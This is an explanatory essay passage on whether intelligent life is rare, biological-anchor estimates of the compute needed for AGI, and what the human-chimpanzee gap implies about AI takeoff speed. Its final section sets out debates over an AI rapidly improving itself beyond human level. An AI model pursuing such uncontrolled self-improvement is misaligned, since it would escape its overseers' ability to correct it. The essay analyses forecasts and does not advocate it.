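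Catastrophes might also change the result of the calculation. Carter's model assumes that a step, once completed, is permanent, but an asteroid could wipe out every species that had benefited from it. If disasters that kill all complex life strike every 100 million years on average, the chance of going 600 million years without one is about 1 in 400. Most planets that produced intelligence would then be those on which the later steps happened in quick succession. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, by Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, extends Carter's model to include evolutionary dead ends and catastrophes that undo steps. If such catastrophes are common, several hard steps could have happened close together in the recent past, and the figure of half a percent would be too low. Shulman and Bostrom think this objection is weak at plausible rates of catastrophe,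 because planets with more time also get more chances to complete the steps.

### A Bayesian version

In a 2021 paper, *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Michael Bonsall extended the argument to the dates of earlier steps. Using a simplified Bayesian model, they started with a very broad range of possible waiting times for each major transition and updated on when it happened on Earth, allowing for the fact that observers see only planets where intelligent life evolved. They found that the expected waiting times probably exceed the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Like Carter, they concluded that intelligent life is exceedingly rare if it requires similar transitions elsewhere.

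Much of this conclusion comes from the starting assumptions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the expected waiting time for one step is equally likely to be any of nine values, from 10 million years to a quadrillion (10¹⁵) years, each ten times the last. Six of the nine exceed Earth's 5.5 billion habitable years, so before looking at any fossils you think there is a 67% chance that the step is hard. You then learn that the step took a billion years on Earth. This practically rules out the two shortest values but, as with the locks, hardly distinguishes between the longest ones, so the chance rises only to 75%.

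If the list had stopped at 10 billion years, the same evidence would have raised the chance from 25% to 37%. The fossil date favours a hard step only modestly in both cases. Someone who considers quadrillion-year waiting times as plausible as billion-year ones will agree with Carter, but a biologist who thinks natural selection usually succeeds within a few billion years need not. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledged that exceptionally conservative starting assumptions could reverse their result, as could a different model that explained why the transitions took hundreds of millions of years without relying on rare chance events.

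### Oxygen and the habitability windows

Mills and colleagues proposed such a model in 2025. They think evolution could have produced each major step fairly reliably once the environment allowed it, and that the environment changed slowly. Carter had treated the Earth as habitable throughout, but for most of its history the air had too little oxygen for humans to breathe.

For roughly the first half of Earth's history the air contained almost no oxygen. Photosynthetic microbes raised the level permanently between about 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, though it stayed well below today's. It settled near its present value only about 400 million years ago.

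| Step | Oxygen needed, as a share of today's level | When the air had enough |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with nuclei | 0.001–0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago, perhaps earlier |
| Animals | Perhaps 0.1–1% | Disputed, but not in the first half of Earth's history |
| Humans | 53–59% | Reliably since about 400 million years ago |
| Industry that burns fuel | At least 88% | At about the same time |

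The figure for humans comes from the highest permanently inhabited villages. The figure for animals is the least certain. In one experiment, researchers took a yeast that forms many-celled clusters and grew it at several oxygen levels. The clusters became much larger with no oxygen and at 72% of today's level, but stayed near their original size at 27%. A little oxygen may therefore have held back large bodies more than a complete lack of it. But yeast cells can't swim, whereas the ancestors of animals probably had beating tails that could have moved oxygen-rich water through a colony.

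On this account, 91% of Earth's history had passed before humans could have lived here. If the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and will close in a billion years, we arrived less than a third of the way through it. Carter's starting point, the near-coincidence between our arrival and the end of habitability, is then mostly a result of counting the time before humans could have lived here.

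Carter had answered an earlier version of this objection in his 2007 paper. If some outside cause delayed the oxygen, he wrote, then less than a billion years of the window have passed and about a billion remain. Humans would have arrived around the middle, which would bring back his original estimate of one or two hard steps. But he thought it more plausible that life controlled the oxygen. Burial keeps the carbon in dead organisms from recombining with oxygen, and Carter followed the palaeontologist William Schopf in suggesting that sexual reproduction increased the variety of organisms and so the amount of burial. The rise of oxygen would then be the result of a hard step rather than an alternative to one.

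Mills and colleagues agree that life produced the oxygen but doubt that luck was involved. They cite models in which oxygen would eventually reach modern levels once photosynthesis had evolved. They also argue that photosynthesis itself may have evolved only once because the first microbes to have it crowded out any that began to evolve it later.

Their model doesn't explain why oxygen took about 4 billion years to build up in the air of a planet with a habitable lifetime of 5.5 billion. This is much like Carter's original coincidence, with geology in place of biology. Mills and colleagues accept that oxygen might rise faster, more slowly or not at all on other planets, and that nobody knows whether Earth is typical. They say that if the rise was improbable, a version of the hard-steps model with geological steps would survive. Their model also doesn't explain why no species developed technology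 for 400 million years after there was enough oxygen. That is a short time compared with the history of life, but long enough for many groups of large animals to have evolved and died out.

On either model, much of the wait may have been for things engineers can skip, such as breathable air or cells with nuclei, so its length is poor evidence that brains are hard to design.

Mills and colleagues offer a testable alternative to Carter's model and do not claim to have refuted it. They propose two lines of research on Earth. Biologists would examine whether each candidate step happened only once and, if so, whether competition prevented a repeat. Earth scientists would work out the temperature, oxygen, salinity and other conditions that each step required, and compare these with reconstructions of when Earth first met them. If a step became possible long before it happened, the environment would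 be a poor explanation for the delay.

Telescopes could provide a further test by measuring the gases around Earth-like planets orbiting other stars. If the origin of life is a hard step, signs of life should be rare. If life begins easily but oxygen-producing photosynthesis is hard to evolve, many planets should have atmospheres like that of the early Earth and very few should have much oxygen. If there are no hard steps, atmospheres like those from every stage of Earth's history should be common, with more oxygen on older planets, and the oldest planets should often show signs of technology. Finding oxygen on many planets would support the view of Mills and colleagues on the early steps, but it would not show whether the step from clever animals to humans was hard.

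## Using brains and evolution to estimate the computing power needed

A biological anchor is an estimate of the computing power needed for AGI, based on either brains or evolution. Some forecasters have estimated how much computing a human brain does. Several others have tried to estimate how many computer operations would match the evolution of nervous systems. They count only part of the four billion years before humans, because some of that time went to developments that engineers can skip, such as the air becoming breathable.

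The estimates use two units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOP per second. Running a finished mind requires a sustained rate of computation, measured in FLOP/s. Finding or training one requires a total number of operations, measured in FLOP, which a developer can do quickly on many computers or slowly on a few.

### The brain and the lifetime anchor

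Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, tried four methods and consulted more than 30 experts. His main method multiplies three quantities:

- The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other.
- Each synapse receives between 0.1 and 1 signals per second on average.
- A computer might need between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce what each signal does, including its effects on learning.

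Together these give 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Another method scales up from the retina, which neuroscientists understand better than most of the brain. Physics also suggests an upper limit, because erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain using 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

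In a summary for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that commissioned the work, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks. A single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about that many operations per second in the low-precision arithmetic that suits neural networks. If he is right, the cost of running a human-level mind is not much of a barrier, but his estimate assumes that someone already has the right software.

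Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast shows why that assumption matters. As Yudkowsky recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Moravec used the retina to estimate that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, and predicted strong AI around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach that speed. Japan's Earth Simulator was already running at about 3.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2002, but nobody knew what program would produce strong AI.

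The lifetime anchor assumes that training a machine takes about as much computing as a human brain does from birth to adulthood. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing speed gives totals from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. The anchor counts only computing done after birth, so it assumes that engineers can supply a starting structure as good as the one evolution gives a child.

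### Replaying evolution on a computer

Engineers who could not design that structure might be able to evolve it. Shulman and Bostrom call this the argument from evolutionary algorithms. Its first premise, shared with the argument from problem difficulty, is that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. Its second premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, in a reasonable time, as much selection as took place in our evolutionary past. The conclusion is that engineers will be able to evolve human-level intelligence in a computer.

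Whether computers will be fast enough depends on how much computing evolution did, which Shulman and Bostrom tried to estimate. They left out evolution before nervous systems, because computers run on electricity and the chemistry of cells doesn't need to be reinvented for them. This excludes most of evolution's trials, since the world has about 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar microbes but only about 10¹⁹ insects.

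They then estimated the number of neurons. If every insect had as many as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons in the world. Allowing ten times as many for all animals gives 10²⁵. Humans before farming added almost nothing to this total, because there were fewer than 10 million of them with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons each, which makes fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons.

Replaying a billion years of this in one year requires a computer that runs the simulation a billion times faster than life. The speed it needs is therefore

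10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × FLOP/s per neuron.

The last number depends on how much detail the simulation includes.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the whole replay |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple model of one neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Detailed model with many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

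Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end appears to be a mistake. Their inputs give 10³⁴, and getting 10³¹ would require assuming that each neuron needs only a thousandth of an operation per second. Bostrom repeated the 10³¹ figure in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Because of this error, the paper underestimates the computing power needed for the replay by a factor of a thousand. The fastest supercomputer at the time of writing performed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and the paper assumes that computers improve tenfold every 6.7 years. At that rate, reaching 10³¹ FLOP/s would take about 100 years, and reaching 10³⁴ would take about 120. Correcting the error therefore strengthens the paper's conclusion that a century of such progress would not be enough.

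Natural selection was also an inefficient way to produce intelligence, because it did not select for intelligence specifically. It kept producing mutations that had always been lethal, and much of the selection acted on contests between parasites and immune systems. Engineers could select for intelligence alone, with a series of steadily harder tests. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding this inefficiency could reduce the computing power needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that they know of no good way to narrow the range.

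That uncertainty makes the estimate nearly uninformative. A year at 10³⁴ FLOP/s is about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cutting that by 5 orders of magnitude would leave a project beyond any computer now planned, while cutting it by 25 would leave one that a good laptop could finish within a day or so. It is reasonable to treat the figure as a loose upper bound, but it gives little indication of how far below that bound the actual computing requirement lies.

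Even as an upper bound, this estimate omits the computing power needed to simulate an environment. Animals evolved in the physical world, but engineers would have to simulate one. If intelligence could evolve only in a world simulated accurately down to the molecules, the computing power required would be out of reach. Shulman and Bostrom think this is unlikely, and expect an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning to work better than a copy of nature.

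### If only one planet in N succeeds

Repeating Earth's amount of selection once is enough only if that amount usually produces intelligence. The selection effect means that we would see one success here even if nearly all similar planets failed. Suppose that one planet in *N* succeeds. An engineer who replays evolution until it works will then need *N* attempts on average, so

expected cost = *N* × cost of one replay.

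For a 95% chance of at least one success, the engineer needs about 3*N* replays. If *N* is 1,000 and each replay takes 10⁴¹ FLOP, reaching the first success takes 10⁴⁴ FLOP on average. In Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence scenario, *N* is 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and no conceivable computer could run that many replays. But *N* covers only luck that the simulation has to repeat, so a rare accident in the origin of life would not raise it.

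Engineers can also save their progress. If intelligence required three lucky changes to the brain, each with a 1 in 100 chance of happening in its third of the replay, getting all three in the same replay would take a million complete replays on average. An engineer who saved the simulation after each success and restarted from there would need about 100 attempts at each third, or the equivalent of 100 complete replays. This works only if the engineer can recognise a lucky change when it happens, which may be difficult if its benefits come much later.

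Most forecasts based on evolution have left out *N*, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. That choice is easier to defend under the self-indication assumption than under the self-sampling assumption.

### Cotra's 2020 report

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, combined several anchors in her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, which Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes defines as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". Such AI need not match humans at everything. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* cites a 2023 survey in which Cotra's report was the second most common source for respondents' views on when such AI will arrive, after their own models.

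Cotra asked how much computing power it would take to train a transformative system with 2020 methods, and when developers would be able to afford it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, explains that this method treats computing power as the main bottleneck.

Three of her six anchors concern a neural network about as large as a brain. They differ in horizon length, which is roughly how long the network has to act before its developers can tell whether a change has improved it. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, whereas one that runs a company might have to wait a year. In round numbers close to hers, such a network performs 10¹⁶ operations for each second of experience and needs 10¹³ training examples, so

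training cost ≈ 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ × horizon length in seconds.

A horizon of 30 seconds gives 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about eight hours gives 3 × 10³³, and a year gives 3 × 10³⁶.

| Anchor | Basis | Rough cost in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain growing up, with an allowance for machines being less efficient | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network and examples lasting seconds or minutes | 3 × 10³⁰ | 20% |
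| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network and examples lasting hours or days | 3 × 10³³ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network and examples lasting months or years | 3 × 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computing by animals' nervous systems since neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% was for the possibility that every anchor is too low. Cotra raised the lifetime anchor from 10²⁴ to around 10²⁸ because things people build are often much less efficient than their natural counterparts.

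Her evolution anchor is 10²⁵ FLOP/s, for all the animals alive at a typical time, multiplied by 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. Most of those animals are nematodes, tiny worms with a few hundred neurons each. The total is close to 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, although they counted mostly insects.

Ahuja and Schmidt checked the anchor using the energy that reaches Earth in sunlight. They got an upper bound of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP by assuming that energy is converted into operations as efficiently as in the human brain, and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the less efficient human body. The agreement with the anchor is less impressive than it looks. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, all the sunlight that falls on Earth in a billion years would be enough for about 10⁴⁷ FLOP at the brain's efficiency, so their result must depend on counting less than a millionth of that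 sunlight.

To get a date, Cotra projected three trends: the falling price of computing, rising spending on the largest training runs, and better algorithms, which reduce the computing needed for a given result. If *C(y)* is the computing that developers can afford in year *y*, measured by what it could achieve with the methods of 2020, then

P(transformative AI by year *y*) = Σ weight of anchor × P(cost of anchor ≤ *C(y)*), summed over the anchors.

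If we simplify by treating each compute requirement in the table as exact, the anchors within reach once developers can afford 10³³ FLOP have a total weight of 35%. Adding the medium-horizon anchor raises the total to 65%, so the 50% date is close to the year when developers can first afford the compute for that anchor.

The report gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The evolution anchor hardly affects the first two figures, because it requires far more computing than the others, but it matters more for the 2100 figure. Cold Takes argues that if Cotra's trends hold, even the anchors that require the most computing will probably become affordable before 2100. Shulman and Bostrom were more pessimistic about reaching a similar amount of computing. They expected more hardware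 or longer runs to add only a few orders of magnitude, and they did not count on savings from cleverer search, which they could not estimate.

### Whether brains and machines use computing in comparable ways

Yudkowsky rejects the whole method. He says nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with the 20 watts that a brain uses, because brains and chips obviously use energy in different ways. He argues that they also use computation in different ways, and that people miss this only because they don't know how either a brain or a future AGI would use it.

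Yudkowsky notes that a neuron can fire at most about 200 times per second, so a brain must do half a second's work in about 100 successive steps, with billions of neurons working in parallel. A chip can perform billions of steps in succession. A fast serial machine can always imitate many slow parallel ones by taking their steps in turn, but the reverse is not generally possible. He concludes that a good enough designer could build a human-level mind that needs fewer operations per second than the brain does.

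In his view, the date of AGI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to plot. Knowledge rarely goes backwards, so the computing needed should fall over time in ways nobody can foresee. He therefore regards the evolution anchor as a predictable overestimate, since it estimates the computing needed by people with no idea how to design a mind.

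In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky treats the report as a tool that forecasters should combine with other evidence. That description is fair, but it doesn't answer the charge that the tool is useless. A stronger defence is that the performance of neural networks has improved fairly predictably as developers used more computing to train them, and nothing similar was true of the electricity they used. Computing is therefore a much better variable to track than energy. But this would be true even if nobody had ever measured a brain, so it supports Cotra's trends much more than her anchors.

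Cotra had also allowed for growing knowledge by assuming that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky objected that, at this rate, programmers in 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a top professional at Go in 2016, with the methods of their day and only 8 to 16 times as much computing. He finds this absurd because those methods would have failed at almost any scale. His objection is strong against using one constant rate across decades, but weaker over a few years in which researchers keep refining the same basic method.

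Yudkowsky gave mixture-of-experts networks, in which each piece of input passes through only part of the network, as an example of the sort of idea that could reduce the computing needed for training, though he didn't expect this one to succeed. Such networks are now common. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion adjustable numbers but uses only 37 billion of them for each token of text, so training it took about one-eighteenth of the operations that a network using all of them would have needed. Yudkowsky was right that new ideas would reduce the computing needed, but this saving is also easy to express as a multiplier on computing, as Cotra's model requires.

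### The anchors since 2020

Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per adjustable number per token of training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Developers have since become more secretive, so outside researchers have to infer the figures for most leading models, as Epoch AI did for GPT-4 and Grok 4.

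| Model | Year | Training cost in FLOP | Compared with the lifetime anchor of 10²⁴ | Factor by which it falls short of the evolution anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 times | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 times | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 times | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 times | 2 × 10¹⁴ |

xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That amount is above the lifetime anchor even if the brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range.

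The simple lifetime anchor has failed as a prediction. Training GPT-4 used about 20 times as much computing as a brain does in 32 years, but GPT-4 could not do most of the jobs a 32-year-old can learn. Cotra expected something like this, so she raised the figure and gave it a weight of only 5%. The failure also fits the view that evolution gives a child's brain much of its ability to learn.

The report's dates have also held up poorly, although much of its reasoning has held up well. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing that computing would drive progress and roughly predicting how much companies would spend on it. Her largest mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year. According to Epoch AI's data, the gain was about 200%, a tripling.

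Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time because she thought progress would be slower on a transformative system than on a narrow benchmark. Alexander gives a reason to expect faster progress instead. By 2019 researchers had already found most of the easy savings for a task like AlexNet's, while methods for the largest models still had much room to improve.

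According to Alexander's figures, earlier models predicted that the combined effect of more computing and better algorithms would grow 3.6-fold each year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Compounded over five years, these rates give factors of about 600 and 140,000.

Alexander adds that correcting such rates gives a forecast of about 2030. He relies on John Crox's 2025 recalculation of Tom Davidson's model, a successor to Cotra's that had pointed to the early 2040s. But the faster growth rates moved the date only to late 2034. The rest of the change came from lowering the computing needed to automate the whole economy from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³². The lower figure rests on an assumption unrelated to brains, that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research. The new date is still a forecast, so its agreement with current opinion doesn't confirm the model.

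Cotra's anchors assume 2020 methods, so a fair comparison must include later improvements in algorithms. If efficiency tripled every year, training Grok 4 in 2025 was equivalent to using about 3⁵ × 5 × 10²⁶, or 10²⁹, FLOP with 2020 methods. This is above even her raised lifetime anchor but about 25 times below the short-horizon one. At 10.7-fold growth per year, the largest training runs would reach the short-horizon anchor around the end of 2026 and the medium-horizon anchor in late 2029.

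Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor is already ruled out, because AI systems can complete tasks much longer than a few seconds and AGI has not arrived. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures task length by the time skilled people need. However, this differs from Cotra's horizon length, which concerns training. Developers train language models largely by having them predict the next token, which gives immediate feedback, and some of these models can now complete programming tasks that take people hours. This suggests that short training examples can teach longer tasks than the medium and long anchors assume, which makes the short-horizon anchor seem more plausible.

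Researchers still disagree about what went wrong. Alexander mostly blames one bad parameter, and finds no change of method as large as the one he thinks Yudkowsky expected. Others point to "reasoning" models, which improve their answers by doing more computing after training. The report's anchors for training did not cover this possibility. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised the model for using single fixed values for its growth rates, which made it too confident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander now regards as typical.

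Yudkowsky's criticism is harsher. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he claims that Open Philanthropy's late dates, with Cotra's as his main example, were badly reasoned and influenced funding, though he invites readers to correct him. His scepticism about Cotra's date has held up better than the date itself. But brains may still be useful for estimating the computing power needed. Alexander notes that a single anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same date as all six anchors together, so with better growth rates it would have given a much earlier date.

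No one has come close to testing the evolution anchor. Even in 2020 terms, Grok 4's training used only about a trillionth of that computing power. If developers build AGI with 10³⁰ or 10³⁴ FLOP, the anchor will have been a correct upper bound but far too high to be useful for planning. It could be too low only if intelligence needed many replays of evolution or a simulated world that took a lot of computing power to run, and engineers found nothing better than blind selection. They already train neural networks by gradient descent, which calculates how to change each adjustable number to reduce the network's errors, whereas natural selection depends on useful mutations occurring by chance.

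## What the gap between humans and chimpanzees suggests about the speed of AI progress

Estimates of the computing power needed for AGI do not show how quickly machines will improve once they get close to human level. People who expect rapid progress at that stage often point to the gap between humans and chimpanzees. The two lineages split about 6 million years ago, or roughly 240,000 generations. Human brains are now about three times as large as chimpanzee brains. Humans have built nuclear reactors and landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and fish for termites with twigs.

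If a modest change to an ape's brain produced the gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans, a modest change to an AI system might have a similarly large effect, and AI could go from well below human level to far above it within months. Whether this follows depends on what changed during human evolution and whether anything similar can happen in an AI system.

### What changed in the brain

Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, in a brain about three times as large. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a liquid of loose cell nuclei, counting a small sample and scaling up. Her method gives about 86 billion for a human brain. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* estimates 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas.

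Among primates, brain mass grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. Among rodents it grows much faster, and Herculano-Houzel has calculated that a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain fits every scaling rule known for primates, including the ratio of neurons in the cerebral cortex to neurons elsewhere. On this evidence, the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, remarkable only for its total number of neurons.

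Humans do not have the most neurons of any animal. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant. But 97.5% of these were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and the elephant's cortex had only about a third as many neurons as a human's. The number of cortical neurons might therefore matter more for intelligence than the total, but humans may not have the most of those either. Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the usual human figure of 16 billion.

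Comparisons of neuron counts are rough. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies that found averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons in the human cortex. In each study, some people had at least twice as many as others. Part of that variation may be measurement error, but if healthy people really differ this much, neuron count alone cannot explain why nearly all of them can learn a language and no chimpanzee can.

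Some evidence suggests that human and chimpanzee brains differ in more than size. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* describes a study in which researchers digitally stretched chimpanzee brains to match human ones and found that parts of the prefrontal and temporal cortex had grown more than the rest. It also repeats an old estimate that the prefrontal cortex makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's. But in 2016, Herculano-Houzel's group counted neurons and found that the prefrontal region held about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. Estimates of the region's relative size depend partly on where researchers draw its borders.

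The genetic changes that enlarged the human brain may have been small. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that slight changes in gene regulation, which prolonged growth before birth, could account for much of the difference. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues put ARHGAP11B, a gene that humans have and chimpanzees lack, into marmoset fetuses, which then grew a larger neocortex with more folds. The researchers did not let the marmosets be born, so nobody knows whether they would have been cleverer.

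### Yudkowsky's inference and Hanson's reply

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog how fast AI would advance. Yudkowsky defended what both called "foom". *Foom & Doom 1* describes the typical scenario as one in which a small team builds a system that improves itself from unimpressive to far beyond human level within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power.

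Yudkowsky's argument from the human case, which he has repeated since, has four steps:

1. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it could add only a limited number after the human and chimpanzee lineages split.
2. Those changes gave humans many abilities at once. Brains that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals could also design a nuclear plant.
3. Some small changes to a mind must therefore greatly increase the number of domains it can learn.
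4. AI developers may find such a change, and they could then run the improved system on a hundred times as many chips.

The first step agrees with the estimate that at most one hard step has occurred since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. The fourth step has no counterpart in evolution, because an ape with a better brain design could not grow a brain a hundred times larger.

A cruder version of the argument considers only size. Training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 1,700 times as much computing as training GPT-3 in 2020, which amounts to tripling about every nine months. If tripling the size of an ape's brain is enough to produce human intelligence, tripling the size of a neural network might produce a comparable gain in less than a year.

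In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) warned against using the growth of our ancestors' brains to show how intelligence varies with brain size. He asked how much a mind gains from each improvement to its thinking, and whether it can use that gain to make further improvements. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection enlarges a brain only while the benefit of extra neurons outweighs the energy they use. Yudkowsky inferred from the growth of our ancestors' brains that each extra neuron was becoming more valuable, presumably because the brain's design was improving. On this reading, the growth is evidence of better design.

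Extra neurons could also have become easier to fuel. Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors escaped a limit on energy that still applies to other apes, probably by cooking their food. If she is right, brains could have grown without any improvement in design, which would weaken Yudkowsky's inference.

Hanson expected AI to advance through many small improvements made by many firms, which would trade and copy them. He also emphasised that humans got ahead of other animals by sharing knowledge. He still expected progress to speed up. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years since industry began. He thought machine minds might cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. The main dispute was whether one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world.

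### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gave the most influential answer to the argument from chimpanzees. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects it to be continuous. His answer has three parts:

- Natural selection was not selecting chimpanzees for technology or science. A chimpanzee's success depends on finding food, mates and allies, so simple changes that would have made it much better at designing tools could have gone unused for millions of years.
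- What natural selection favours can change quickly. Once our ancestors began to benefit from tools and teaching, selection for those skills may have become much stronger. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems all the time.
- Natural selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even when their group gains a great deal.

Paul Christiano wrote that evolution "changes continuously on the narrow metric it is optimizing", but that other traits can change very fast. Developers optimise for usefulness, so he expected usefulness to improve steadily. He argued that someone will build a slightly worse version of any powerful AI first, and that this version will already transform the world.

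Christiano turned this into a prediction that the world economy will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% today, so this is slow only in comparison with foom. In a written discussion, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) considered an AI that doubles the speed of AI research. Christiano suggested that the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three months. If the intervals kept halving, the speed would become unlimited within a year.

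Yudkowsky replied that natural selection did not select early humans for physics either, yet it produced minds that could learn it. He accepted that progress may look somewhat different when engineers aim for generality. But he thought Christiano had only given a reason why the human case might not apply, and had not described in any detail an AI that could double the world economy without quickly leading to something far more powerful.

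Yudkowsky also argued that small improvements in a design can have large effects. Humans have travelled to the Moon, but he pointed out that there are no "chimpanzees with spaceships that get 10% of the way to the Moon". He compared this to a nuclear reactor, where each neutron leads to new ones. If 1,000 neutrons each lead to an average of 0.999 new ones, practically none are left after 10,000 generations, while an average of 1.001 gives about 22 million. Similarly, an AI that is slightly too weak to keep improving itself could differ very little in design from one that can.

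The reactor example shows that a system whose output feeds back into it can change suddenly, but not that AI will. A reaction with a multiplication factor of 1.001 also grows slowly at first. How quickly an AI would advance depends on how long each round of improvement takes, and new chips, experiments and training runs all take time.

Richard Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, split Christiano's argument into two claims. He gave a 50% probability to the claim that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple change that makes AI much more powerful. If the argument requires both claims and they are independent, it has a 15% chance of holding. Ngo called his numbers very rough and said that writing the essay had moved him only slightly towards expecting a very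 fast takeoff.

Ngo's doubt about the second claim seems well founded. Researchers largely neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in 1969. Ngo asks whether an observer of chimpanzees who had never seen culture would have predicted how much they could gain from it. He also points out that an overlooked idea may matter more if someone finds it later, because there will be more computing power to apply to it.

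But Ngo gives a good reason to expect smoother progress from machines than from apes. People can do whatever parts of a job an AI cannot, so a system with large gaps in its abilities can still be useful. An animal must itself do everything necessary for its survival.

### The cultural explanation

Human brains were about their present size 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and the first aeroplane flew in 1903. Changes to the brain over the last 12,000 years cannot explain much of what people achieved in that time. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their success mainly to knowledge that accumulates over generations, and much less to individual cleverness.

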